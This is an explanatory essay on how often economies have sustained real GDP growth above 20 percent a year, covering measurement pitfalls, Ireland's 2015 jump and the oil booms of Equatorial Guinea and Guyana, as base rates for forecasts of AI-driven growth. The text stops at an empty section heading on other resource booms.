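# Base rates for sustained national growth above 20 percent a year, and how to use them in forecasts of AI-driven growth

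## What growth above 20 percent a year means

Economic growth is "sustained" above 20 percent a year here if it averages more than that rate for at least five years, measured from the country's previous peak output. Such growth appears to have happened only in small economies that were not already rich when it began, and only with an unusual cause, such as the start of large-scale oil production in Equatorial Guinea and Guyana.

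The threshold matters now because some people in and around the AI industry expect growth of this order in rich countries. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several such statements in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* discusses 30 percent and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has spoken of economic "doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Most economists expect growth in the low single digits. In a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected large advances in AI but US growth close to its past trend. According to the paper's abstract, the median forecast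 was 2.5 percent a year in every group, including employees of AI companies, so the highest public forecasts are a poor guide to what the typical person in the industry expects.

### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Final goods and services are those bought by the end user, so a loaf of bread counts at its full price and the flour in it is not counted again. Production counts toward the GDP of the country where it takes place, whoever owns the business. The IMF's *Measuring GDP* gives the example of a German-owned factory in the United States, which adds to American GDP. Likewise, oil that a foreign company pumps off the coast of a small country adds to that country's GDP, even if much of the profit goes abroad.

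GDP excludes unpaid work at home and the black market. Statisticians also subtract nothing for the natural resources a country uses up, as the definition in Our World in Data's *Annual growth of GDP per capita* (2024) states. Extracting a barrel of oil therefore raises that year's GDP, even though it leaves the country with a smaller reserve.

Real GDP is GDP with price changes removed. Suppose an economy bakes 100 loaves one year and sells them at $1 each, then bakes 110 the next year and sells them at $1.20. The value of its output has risen 32 percent, from $100 to $132, but it has produced only 10 percent more bread. Statisticians remove price changes for the whole economy with a price index called the deflator. Without it, high inflation would look like rapid growth, and so would a doubling of the oil price in an oil-exporting country. All growth rates from here on are real unless stated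 otherwise.

GDP per person is total GDP divided by the population, so the two grow at different rates whenever the population changes. If output per person rises by 2 percent and the population by 1 percent, total GDP rises by about 3 percent. The two are easy to confuse in arguments about AI, because the best-known long-run figure for the United States is per person, while the survey forecast of 2.5 percent is for total GDP. The 20 percent threshold applies to total GDP, which makes it slightly easier to reach, since a country that draws in many foreign workers can raise its total output quickly without making the average resident richer.

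### Rates and levels

A level is an amount, such as the value of everything a country produced last year. A growth rate is the percentage by which that amount changed from one year to the next. Growth compounds, because each year's increase applies to a total that already includes the earlier increases. If output starts at Y and grows at a rate g every year, then after t years it has reached

Y × (1 + g)^t

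and the time it takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent a year output doubles in about 35 years. At 20 percent it takes 3.8 years, and at 30 percent about 2.6. A common shortcut divides 70 by the percentage. It works well at 2 percent and drifts at high rates: at 20 percent it gives 3.5 years, which is somewhat too short.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
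|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 15.1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 15.4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3.7 times | 13.8 times | 51.2 times |
| 100% | 1.0 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 32,768 times |

Growth of 20 percent a year for five years, the minimum that counts as sustained, multiplies output by about 2.5. Over ten years, it multiplies output by about 6.2. Doubling the growth rate from 10 to 20 percent more than doubles the total increase in output, and the gap widens with time. Over 30 years, an economy growing 10 percent a year becomes about 17 times as large, while one growing 20 percent a year becomes about 237 times as large.

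Small differences in growth rates also add up. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that US real GDP would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 if it grew 2.5 percent a year, and $54.7 trillion, a quarter more, if it grew 3.5 percent.

A forecast of how much larger an economy will be in T years can also be converted into an annual growth rate by taking the T-th root of the multiple and subtracting one. Doubling in 15 years requires 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold increase over the same period requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its original size. Moll and Imas recommend starting with the multiple. They suspect that most people who first estimate how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then convert the answer, will arrive at much lower rates than people who name a growth rate directly. Growth would not jump overnight,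 and starting with the multiple also shows how much faster later growth must be to make up for a slow start. If an economy grows at 2 percent for the first five of those 15 years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the other ten to double on time.

Mixing up levels and rates can make a forecast sound far bolder than it is. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises by 19 percent. This is a one-time change in level. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and the boost would then end. The confusion can also run the other way. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe an "extreme" scenario, to which they attach no probability, where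 growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. GDP in 2030 is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. That is a very large gain for so short a period, but less than half the 73 percent that three years of 20 percent growth would bring relative to no growth.

Another unit that causes confusion is percentage points added to normal growth, which many studies of AI use to state its effect. In this unit, "plus 1" means a rise from 2 to 3 percent a year. The table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) ranges from 0.07 to 30 extra points a year.

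Because growth compounds, a compound rate describes several years of growth better than a simple average of the yearly rates. If an economy grows by 80 percent in one year and by 5 percent in each of the next four, the simple average is 20 percent, but output ends up 2.2 times as high, compared with 2.5 times after five years at a steady 20 percent. The compound rate is 17 percent, which is the steady rate that would produce the same 2.2-fold increase. Fast growth may also be recovery from an earlier fall. An economy that loses half its output and then grows by 20 percent a year takes 3.8 years to return to its earlier level, which is why growth should be counted from the previous peak.

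### How fast economies normally grow

Economists call the country or countries with the highest levels of technology and income the frontier, and they usually use the United States to represent it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts frontier growth at about 2 percent a year per person since 1900. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the same figure for the United States over 150 years. American income per person fell sharply in the Great Depression and rebounded around the Second World War, but over the long run it has stayed very close to steady 2 percent growth. Davidson notes that the pattern is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

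Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Computing is the most striking example. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power that was available in the early 1970s, yet growth over that half-century was not unusual. One possible explanation is that even very important technologies do little to growth as a whole. Another, raised by Conversable Economist, is that the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. The record of steady growth alone cannot show which is right.

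Poorer countries can grow faster by adopting methods and equipment that richer countries already use, which is called catch-up growth. One side of the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* cites China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as economies that reached double-digit rates this way. In the fastest of the large catch-up economies, total GDP grew by about 10 percent a year over long stretches. Growth was higher in single years, and a study by the research group Epoch AI, quoted by Cunningham, treats 12 percent as comparable to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

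Growth of 20 percent a year is about twice the pace of the fastest large catch-up economies and roughly ten times that of frontier economies. At 2 percent a year, income per person rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. At 20 percent, the same rise would take a little over 16 years. In the debate about AI, "explosive growth" means an even faster pace, which Davidson defines as growth of world output above 30 percent a year.

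### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases a forecaster accepts as comparable. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give an example in their book *Superforecasting*, quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015). Someone who knows a good deal about a family called the Renzettis has to guess whether they own a pet. A skilled forecaster first looks up the share of American households that own a pet, about 62 percent, and only then adjusts that figure for what is particular to the Renzettis. American households are the reference class, and 62 percent is the base rate.

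The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of this order from a bad forecast. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how much longer the book would take. The answers clustered around two years, but the team took another eight years to finish. After collecting the answers, Kahneman had asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. His own guess had been in line with everyone else's, because until then he had not connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own.

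Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the first kind of estimate the inside view and the second the outside view. The inside view failed because it was based on the plan and the progress so far, and left out the divorces, illnesses and quarrels over coordination that later delayed the work. Each such event is too unlikely to include in a plan, but some will almost certainly occur during a long project, and the records of past projects already include their effects. A forecast of economic growth built step by step from what a new technology can do is open to the same error, because it includes only the obstacles its author has thought of.

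Kahneman calls the close match between the forecast for the textbook and the outcome a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Some experimental evidence supports teaching people to think this way. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module during four years of forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. Comparison classes were the first of ten items in the module, so base rates can account for only part of the gain, and forecasting geopolitical events differs from forecasting a decade of economic growth.

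The base rate depends on the reference class. The class of all national economies includes a few cases of sustained growth above 20 percent, among oil producers, but the class of economies that were already rich appears to have none. Some of the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey used the narrower class when they wrote that sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy has no precedent.

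Davidson points to a different record, world output over 10,000 years. Its growth rate rose from about 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE to 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Extending that pattern gives growth of 30 percent a year within decades, while extending the frontier's record since 1870 gives 2 percent a year per person indefinitely. Davidson gives weight to both. He favors the steady trend for the near future, since it is more recent and rests on better data, and gives the longer series more weight for later dates.

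## Define the event and choose the data

Equatorial Guinea is one of the clearest cases on record of sustained growth above 20 percent a year, yet several reasonable definitions exclude it. Cases are so rare that a single choice about the definition can reduce the count from a handful to zero, so a forecaster should choose the definition before looking at the results.

### What counts as a case

The count uses total GDP, as Davidson's definition of explosive growth does. Using output per person would remove growth that comes only from a larger population. At rates this high the choice rarely matters, but it can determine whether a borderline year counts. Equatorial Guinea's GDP grew 23.8 percent in 1998, according to World Bank data in Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025*. The population grew by about 4 percent, so output per person grew only 19.0 percent, according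 to the World Bank series in *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Counting every economy with a single year of growth above 20 percent is simple and quick, but it includes one-off jumps. The CIA's *Real GDP growth rate* ranks 220 countries and territories by their latest estimates, mostly for 2023. Three exceed 20 percent: Macau at 80.5, Guyana at 33.0 and the Falkland Islands at 25.5. Only Guyana is known for several such years in a row. Macau, a gambling centre, was reopening after the pandemic.

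The required number of years is partly arbitrary. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched the records of 110 countries for periods when growth per person rose by at least 2 percentage points and reached at least 3.5 percent a year. They found 83 episodes when they measured growth over eight years, and would have found 125 over five years or 37 over ten. They call their cut-offs "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and the five-year requirement used here is no less arbitrary. But five years is long enough to dilute a one-off jump, and a small error in the statistics could hardly produce so large a total increase.

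A five-year rule can require growth above 20 percent in every year or only on average. The stricter version prevents a country from qualifying on one enormous year and four ordinary ones, but it excludes Equatorial Guinea. World Bank figures show that the country's economy grew by more than 20 percent in each year from 1996 to 1999, by 18.2 percent in 2000 and by 63.4 percent in 2001. A dip to 18 percent seems a poor reason to exclude an economy that had grown more than sevenfold in five years. Its compound growth from 1996 to 2000 was 50 percent a year, and the average is still 32 percent without 1997, the fastest year. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2006) gives an average of 37 percent a year over the preceding decade. Using the average, and then checking that it stays above 20 percent without the largest year, gives most of the protection of the strict rule without excluding cases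 like this one.

Statistics offices usually report growth relative to the year before, which counts recovery from a slump as growth. Measuring from the previous peak excludes Macau's 80 percent jump, which still left output about a fifth below its 2019 level. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth this way, comparing US output per person in each quarter with the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier.

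Hausmann and colleagues use a weaker test, which requires output after the episode to exceed its earlier peak. The measured growth still includes the whole recovery from the bottom. If output falls from 100 to 40 and then rises to 104 over five years, the episode passes their test with growth of 21 percent a year, but growth over those five years is 0.8 percent a year when measured from the earlier peak. *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* cites Zimbabwe from 2008 as a case that their filter accepts, although the growth came from one or two strong years after a severe downturn.

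The minimum population probably affects the count more than any other choice. Hausmann and colleagues drop every country with fewer than a million people. There are good reasons for this, since small countries have less reliable statistics and a single oilfield can transform one of them in a way that has no parallel in a large economy. But this minimum removes both Equatorial Guinea, whose population was well below a million when its boom began, and Guyana, which has about 800,000 people. None of the 83 episodes that Hausmann and colleagues found comes near 20 percent. The fastest is Haiti after 1990, at 12.7 percent a year per person, and even that figure is doubtful. It seems better to keep small countries in the count and report the result with and without them. A much lower minimum, perhaps 100,000, would still remove places like the Falkland Islands, a British territory with a few thousand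 inhabitants.

Finally, a country can be poor when its fast growth begins and rich when it ends. The World Bank moved Guyana into the high-income group during its oil boom, so classifying countries by income at the end of the episode would make Guyana a developed economy with growth far above 20 percent. Income at the start is the relevant measure for forecasts about AI in the United States, because the United States is already rich.

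### Which data set to use

Four data sets cover most of the world. The World Bank's World Development Indicators are the usual starting point for growth data, and Our World in Data's *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026) describes their coverage and methods. The Penn World Table goes back further for many countries, and its latest version came out in October 2025 (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *Penn World Table*).

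| Data set | Coverage | Years | Treatment of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Development Indicators (World Bank) | More than 200 countries and territories | 1961–2025 for growth | Constant national prices; dollar levels use 2015 as the reference year |
| World Economic Outlook (IMF) | Over 190 economies | From 1980, with forecasts several years ahead | Constant national prices |
| Penn World Table 11.0 | 185 countries | 1950–2023 | Separate series in national prices and in international prices |
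| Maddison Project (2023 release) | 169 countries | To 2022, and many centuries back for a few countries | Output per person in 2011 international dollars |

Many countries have shorter records than these. The World Bank's growth figures for Equatorial Guinea begin in 1981, for example, while the Penn World Table has output from 1960. The start date also determines which events a count can include. The World Bank and IMF series begin too late to cover the recoveries after the Second World War, for which the Maddison Project is the main source. The latest years in the IMF's data set are forecasts and do not belong in a historical count.

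The Penn World Table is designed mainly to compare incomes between countries. Because a haircut costs much less in a poor country than in a rich one, the table revalues output at common international prices, known as purchasing power parity or PPP prices. This can badly distort growth from one year to the next. FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Equatorial Guinea* shows a fall of 9 percent in 2010, while its *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for Equatorial Guinea* shows a rise of 45 percent. The PPP series had fallen 30 percent in 2009, so the 2010 rise left it only 2 percent above its 2008 peak. The oil price also fell and recovered over those two years, which suggests that the swing came from the price conversion rather than from production. Counts of fast growth should therefore use the national-price series.

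Growth figures can change a great deal between editions of the same data set. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared versions 6.1 and 6.2 of the Penn World Table, which appeared four years apart and used very similar data and methods. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one. Across all countries, the differences between the two versions had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points for single-year growth but 1.1 points for 29-year averages. The paper found larger revisions for small economies, for countries with poor data and for years far from the benchmark year in which researchers collected prices. A one-year spike in a small African oil producer has several of these problems, which is another reason to rely on averages over several years.

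These revisions affect lists of growth episodes too. Johnson and colleagues applied the filter from *Growth Accelerations* to both versions and found 100 episodes in all, only 65 of which appeared in both. Agreement was better when Hausmann and colleagues checked their own list against World Bank data. Of the 56 episodes they could compare, 46 appeared in both data sets, although some starting dates differed. In some of the exceptions, the two sources differed widely. Haiti's growth after 1990 was the fastest on their list, at 12.7 percent a year, but the World Bank's data showed a decline of 5.0 percent a year. For Gabon from 1969, the World Bank's data showed growth of 13.7 percent a year and the Penn World Table showed 4.2 percent.

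### How the base year changes measured growth

To remove price changes, statisticians can value the output of every year at the prices of one chosen year, called the base year. Those prices also determine how much weight each industry receives. In an economy that produces oil and other goods, real growth is

g = w × g_oil + (1 − w) × g_other

where w is oil's share of the first year's output, valued at base-year prices. Suppose that oil production rises from 1 million barrels to 4 million, while the rest of the economy grows from $80 million to $84 million. With oil at $10 a barrel, total output rises from $90 million to $124 million, or by 38 percent. With oil at $40 a barrel, it rises from $120 million to $244 million, or by 103 percent. The quantities are the same in both calculations.

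Published figures for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 1997 show how widely estimates can differ. The World Bank gives 150 percent for total GDP. Trading Economics' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Annual Growth Rate* gives 95 percent and credits the Bank of Central African States, the region's central bank. A much earlier estimate from the IMF (1999) was 71 percent.

| Published in | Measure | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
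|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrotrends | World Bank, total GDP | 66.6% | 150.0% | 23.8% |
| FRED | World Bank, GDP per person | 60.3% | 140.5% | 19.0% |
| FRED | Penn World Table, national prices | 34.6% | 95.3% | 17.7% |
| Trading Economics | Bank of Central African States, total GDP | – | 95.3% | – |
| FRED | Penn World Table, PPP prices | 77.7% | 88.6% | −2.6% |
| IMF | Total GDP, as estimated in 1999 | 29.1% | 71.2% | 22.0% |

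The national-price figures from the Penn World Table and Trading Economics are both 95.26 percent. They very likely have a common origin, so they should count as one estimate.

A rough calculation shows how much of the range the weights could explain. The IMF reported that oil production rose from 16,900 barrels a day in 1996 to 56,600 in 1997, an increase of 235 percent, while the rest of the economy grew by 19.4 percent. With these numbers, the formula gives total growth of 71 percent if oil made up 24 percent of output in 1996, 95 percent if it made up 35 percent, and 150 percent if it made up 61 percent. This does not prove that the weights are responsible, because the sources may also have used different production figures. But the choice of base year can certainly change the weights by that much. Equatorial Guinea's statistics institute, INEGE (2021), values output at the prices of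 2006, when a barrel of oil cost more than three times as much as in 1997.

No single base year is correct, because old prices become less relevant as an economy changes and recent prices can misrepresent what mattered decades ago. Many statistics offices now update the weights every year and link the resulting growth rates into a chain, which reduces the problem but does not make old records comparable. The choice of base year makes little difference to the count here, since all the figures for 1997 are far above 20 percent. Average growth over 1996 to 2000 is 50 percent a year in the World Bank data and 34 percent in the Penn World Table's national-price series. A rule that required more than 20 percent in every year would be much more sensitive to the choice of data. The World Bank data contain a run of four such years, while the longest run in the Penn World Table series is two.

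Rebasing can also make an economy appear to grow when it hasn't. When a country updates its base year, its statisticians often add businesses and activities that the old figures missed, which raises measured GDP. The country page *Equatorial Guinea* mentions a rebasing that raised the estimate of GDP by about 30 percent. Joining the new figures to the old ones without adjusting for the overlap would produce a false year of about 30 percent growth. The World Bank's change to a 2015 reference year for all countries doesn't create this problem, because it multiplies each country's whole series by a constant. This leaves the country's growth rates unchanged, although it does alter the weights in regional averages.

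### Ireland in 2015

On paper, Ireland's economy grew by more than 20 percent in 2015. In July 2016 the country's Central Statistics Office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3 percent that year, which the economist Paul Krugman called "leprechaun economics". The office had earlier estimated 7.8 percent, and later revisions put the figure at about 25. Ireland was already a high-income country with an experienced statistics office, and its GDP had already passed its peak from before the 2008 financial crisis.

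Most of the jump came from assets that moved to Ireland on paper. Multinational companies transferred intellectual property, such as patents and software rights, to Irish subsidiaries. Some companies moved their legal headquarters there, and aircraft-leasing firms added planes that mostly fly elsewhere. Ireland's capital stock grew by around €300 billion, or about 40 percent, in one year. Confidentiality rules prevented the statistics office from naming companies, but outside analysts attribute the largest share to Apple, which reorganised its Irish subsidiaries around the start of 2015.

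Low taxes made Ireland attractive for such assets. Yusuf (2021), in *How Four Small Successful Economies Improved Upon the Standard Growth Recipe*, gives Ireland's average corporate tax rate as 12.5 percent, well below the rate in most advanced economies. Yusuf also cites estimates that up to 40 percent of recorded foreign direct investment worldwide is "phantom" investment, which pays for no plant or equipment. Ireland is one of eight economies that together host more than 85 percent of the world's investment in special purpose entities, legal units that often have few or no employees and produce little or nothing where they are registered.

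The income a patent earns after it is transferred to a country adds to that country's GDP, but the transfer itself does not. Suppose an Irish subsidiary owns the design of a phone and pays a factory in China to assemble it. The subsidiary owns the phone, so its sale abroad counts as an Irish export even if the phone never enters Ireland. Statisticians subtract the factory's fee and other costs and record the rest as value added in Ireland. Before the transfer, much of this income would have appeared in the accounts of another country or of a company with no clear tax home. Irish exports rose by more than a third in 2015.

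Economists often use gross national product (GNP) in such cases because it excludes profits that belong to foreigners. But Ireland's GNP still rose by 18.7 percent in 2015. Statisticians do not subtract depreciation, the loss of value of assets as they age, from GNP, so it still included the part of company income that covered the depreciation of the relocated assets. It also included the undistributed profits of companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland.

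An expert group chaired by Philip Lane, then governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, recommended a measure that excludes these items. The statistics office first published it in 2017 as modified gross national income (GNI*). It subtracts depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the undistributed profits of companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland. For 2016, GNI* was about €190 billion and GDP about €275 billion. In current prices, GNI* rose by roughly a tenth in 2015, while GDP rose by about a third. Modified domestic demand, which covers spending by households and the government plus investment other than intellectual property and leased aircraft, grew by about 5 percent in real terms that year, and employment rose by a few percent.

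So Ireland had a good year in 2015, but production by people and machines in the country did not rise by a quarter. The jump also happened only once. Growth returned to single digits the next year and averaged around 10 percent over the five years from 2015, half of what the definition here requires. The five-year rule therefore excludes Ireland even if the person counting knows nothing about its tax system. A one-year rule like the one in the August 2026 bet, which sets the threshold at 15 percent above the previous peak, would have included it.

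This kind of distortion is much less likely to mislead anyone about the United States. Irish GDP rose by about €65 billion in current prices in 2015, and the same sum would have added only about 0.4 percent to American GDP. But it could well happen again in small countries, and AI companies own assets that are easy to move. If an AI company transferred its models to a subsidiary in a small low-tax country, that country's GDP could leap without any increase in world output.

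National accounts can also miss growth. According to notes reproduced by Our World in Data, statisticians often estimate the output of government and other services from wages or the number of employees. If an office used AI to handle the same number of cases with half the staff, this method could show its output falling. A low growth figure is therefore weaker evidence against rapid change in services than in mining or manufacturing, where statisticians can count the output directly.

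### Checklist for a recorded year above 20 percent

1. Start with growth in constant national prices. Reject the year if only a series in current dollars or PPP prices shows the jump.
2. Compare output with its highest earlier level. Reject the year if output is still below that peak; otherwise, count only the growth beyond it.
3. Look for a break in the series, such as a new base year, wider coverage or a change of borders. If there is one, use figures compiled by the same method for both years.
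4. Find the same year in a second data set with a separate origin, and in an older edition of the first. If the estimates fall on both sides of 20 percent, mark the year as disputed and report the count with and without it.
5. Check GDP against employment, household consumption, electricity use and physical output such as barrels of oil. Where multinational companies are large relative to the economy, use a measure like GNI* as well. Reject the year if GDP rose mainly because companies moved assets or profits.
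6. Identify the industry behind the growth. An oil boom is real growth and stays in the count, but it belongs in a separate group when the forecast concerns a diversified economy.
7. Calculate average growth over at least five years from the previous peak. If it is 20 percent or less, the year may be genuine but is not part of a sustained episode. If it is higher, note whether it would stay above 20 percent without the largest year.
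8. Record the country's population and income group for the year before the fast growth began, and use those to decide whether it was small or developed.

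## Separate out booms in small economies built on one industry

In every clear case of sustained growth above 20 percent a year, a small economy started producing oil worth far more than everything else it made. Equatorial Guinea and Guyana are the best documented cases. The booms that began in Libya and Oman in the 1960s very probably qualify too. Simple arithmetic explains both why these booms happen and why they end.

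### How one new industry produces such growth

Take an economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 4 percent a year. Oil companies then start pumping offshore, and their output rises by 40 units a year for four years before leveling off.

| Year | Rest of the economy | Oil | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 104.0 | 40 | 144.0 | 44% |
| 2 | 108.2 | 80 | 188.2 | 31% |
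| 3 | 112.5 | 120 | 232.5 | 24% |
| 4 | 117.0 | 160 | 277.0 | 19% |
| 5 | 121.7 | 160 | 281.7 | 2% |

The companies add 40 units every year, but growth falls from 44 to 19 percent because 40 units is a smaller share of a larger economy. To keep growth at 20 percent, they would have to increase their additions by about 20 percent a year, from about 51 units in the fifth year to 62 in the sixth and 75 in the seventh.

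Four years of expansion in one industry are enough for this economy to pass the five-year test. Output ends up 2.8 times as high, which averages 23 percent a year even with the flat fifth year.

Oil fields also run down. Suppose that oil output falls by 10 percent a year from the sixth year onward while the rest of the economy keeps growing by 4 percent. Total output then shrinks for as long as oil's share of it is above

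4 / (4 + 10) = 29 percent.

Oil starts this phase at 57 percent of output, so total output shrinks for nine years in a row even though the rest of the economy is growing. A real economy usually does worse, because the government has less oil money to spend on roads and buildings, and construction shrinks too.

### Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa, had about 600,000 people in the mid-1990s. Its Alba field began producing condensate, a light oil that comes up with natural gas, in about 1992, and the much larger Zafiro oilfield followed in 1996. The table shows real GDP growth through 2023 from the World Bank series on Macrotrends. The 2024 figure is a later World Bank estimate, and the 2025 figure is from the African Development Bank, via Trading Economics.

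| Year | Growth | Year | Growth | Year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 34.8% | 2004 | 38.0% | 2016 | −8.8% |
| 1993 | 11.0% | 2005 | 16.8% | 2017 | −5.7% |
| 1994 | 16.7% | 2006 | 7.7% | 2018 | −6.2% |
| 1995 | 17.5% | 2007 | 15.3% | 2019 | −5.5% |
| 1996 | 66.6% | 2008 | 17.8% | 2020 | −4.8% |
| 1997 | 150.0% | 2009 | 1.3% | 2021 | 0.9% |
| 1998 | 23.8% | 2010 | −8.9% | 2022 | 3.7% |
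| 1999 | 25.7% | 2011 | 6.5% | 2023 | −5.7% |
| 2000 | 18.2% | 2012 | 8.3% | 2024 | 0.9% |
| 2001 | 63.4% | 2013 | −4.1% | 2025 | −6.0% |
| 2002 | 19.5% | 2014 | 0.4% | | |
| 2003 | 14.0% | 2015 | −9.1% | | |

Equatorial Guinea's output in 2008 was about 82 times its 1991 level, which is average growth of 30 percent a year. Without 1997, the most disputed year, the average is still 24 percent. Part of the increase came from population growth, but output per person still rose about 37-fold, from $349 to $13,048 in 2015 dollars, according to the World Bank series in CEIC's *Equatorial Guinea Gross Domestic Product*.

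The World Bank's *Country Economic Memorandum report on Equatorial Guinea 2025* (2025) puts growth per person at an average of 40 percent a year between 1996 and 2004. This appears to be a simple average of the yearly rates, which overstates growth when the rates vary this much. Worldometer's *Equatorial Guinea GDP* shows output per person rising from $617 in 1995 to $9,209 in 2004, or 35 percent a year compounded. The country was poor when the boom began, and its fastest years were over by 2004, when the World Bank says it reached upper-middle-income status.

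The economy has mostly shrunk since 2013. According to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea*, it contracted by an average of 4.2 percent a year up to 2023 as oil reserves declined and investment fell. Compounding the yearly figures in the table puts output in 2025 about 41 percent below its 2012 level. Output per person fell by 61 percent between 2008 and 2023. Growth still averages about 12 percent a year from 1991 to 2025, but a forecaster who looked only at the first 17 years would have seen no sign of the later decline.

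The government tried to build something that would last. According to the World Bank, the country's stock of roads, ports, buildings and machinery grew more than 100-fold between 1995 and 2020, mostly through public investment. But no other industry grew large enough to replace oil. In 2022 the government spent just 0.9 percent of GDP on education and 0.7 percent on health, and more than half the population still lives in poverty.

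### Guyana

A group of companies led by ExxonMobil began producing oil off Guyana in December 2019. Oil production grew by 860 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Guyana’s oil-driven economy has seen the world’s fastest growth in GDP*.

| Year | Total growth | Growth outside oil |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 43.5% | −7.3% |
| 2021 | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 63.3% | 11.5% |
| 2023 | 33.8% | 12.3% |
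| 2024 | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| 2025 | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| 2026, first half | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| 2026, government forecast | 20.8% | 10.2% |

The 2023 figures are from the World Bank's April 2026 country note, *Guyana*. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from the finance minister's budget speech, as summarised in News Room's *BUDGET 2026* (2026). The 2026 figures are from Kaieteur News' *Pres. Ali touts 33.3% half-year growth* (2026).

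Output grew 5.4-fold between 2019 and 2024, an average of 40 percent a year. Without 2022, the fastest year, the average is still 35 percent. The contrast between the two columns is sharpest in 2020, when the pandemic shrank the rest of the economy but the start of oil production still pushed total growth above 40 percent.

Guyana's oil sector grew by nearly 58 percent in 2024 and the rest of its economy by over 13 percent, according to an IMF statement reproduced in News Room's *Guyana’s economic outlook favourable, Gov’t committed to prudent policies* (2025). For overall growth to be 43.6 percent, oil must have made up about two-thirds of output the year before. Oil therefore contributed about 39 of the 43.6 percentage points.

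Guyana's growth in the non-oil column still depends partly on oil, because the government spends oil revenue on public works. It withdrew 55 percent more from its oil fund in 2025 than in 2024. In the first half of 2026, construction grew by 24.7 percent, while manufacturing grew by 3 percent and agriculture, forestry and fishing together shrank slightly. Without oil, Guyana's growth would probably have been well below 10 percent.

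Guyana's growth slowed in 2025, but by less than the government had expected. The government forecast 10.6 percent in its budget and raised the forecast to 15.2 percent in its mid-year report (DPI Guyana, *Guyana’s economy records 7.5 percent growth in the first half*). The final official figure was 19.3 percent. The IMF also puts growth at over 19 percent (Ignite News, *No clear overheating or competitiveness pressures in Guyana’s economy, IMF says*, 2026), while the World Bank's April estimate was 15.4 percent. By any of these figures, 2025 was the first year since oil production began with growth below 20 percent.

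Guyana's oil output rises in steps because each new field needs its own floating production vessel, a ship that pumps, processes and stores the oil at sea. One of these, the One Guyana, began producing in August 2025. The economy grew 7.5 percent in the first half of 2025 and 33.3 percent in the first half of 2026. The 2026 half-year figure likely overstates growth for the full year, because the second half will be compared with months in which the One Guyana was already producing. The government forecasts 20.8 percent for the full year, and the UN's regional economic commission expects 22 percent, according to Kaieteur News' *ECLAC projects 22% growth for Guyana this year* (2026). The World Bank forecasts 23.5 percent for 2027 and 21.2 percent for 2028, as more vessels start producing.

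It makes more sense to treat Guyana's oil boom as one episode that began in 2019, when the country was middle-income, than to count every five-year window separately. The World Bank moved Guyana into its high-income group in July 2023, based on income in 2022, and if the Bank's forecasts hold, growth will average about 24 percent a year from 2024 to 2028. Counted separately, that window would be a counterexample to the claim that no developed economy has sustained growth above 20 percent. But the growth comes from the same oilfields that made Guyana rich.

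### Other resource booms

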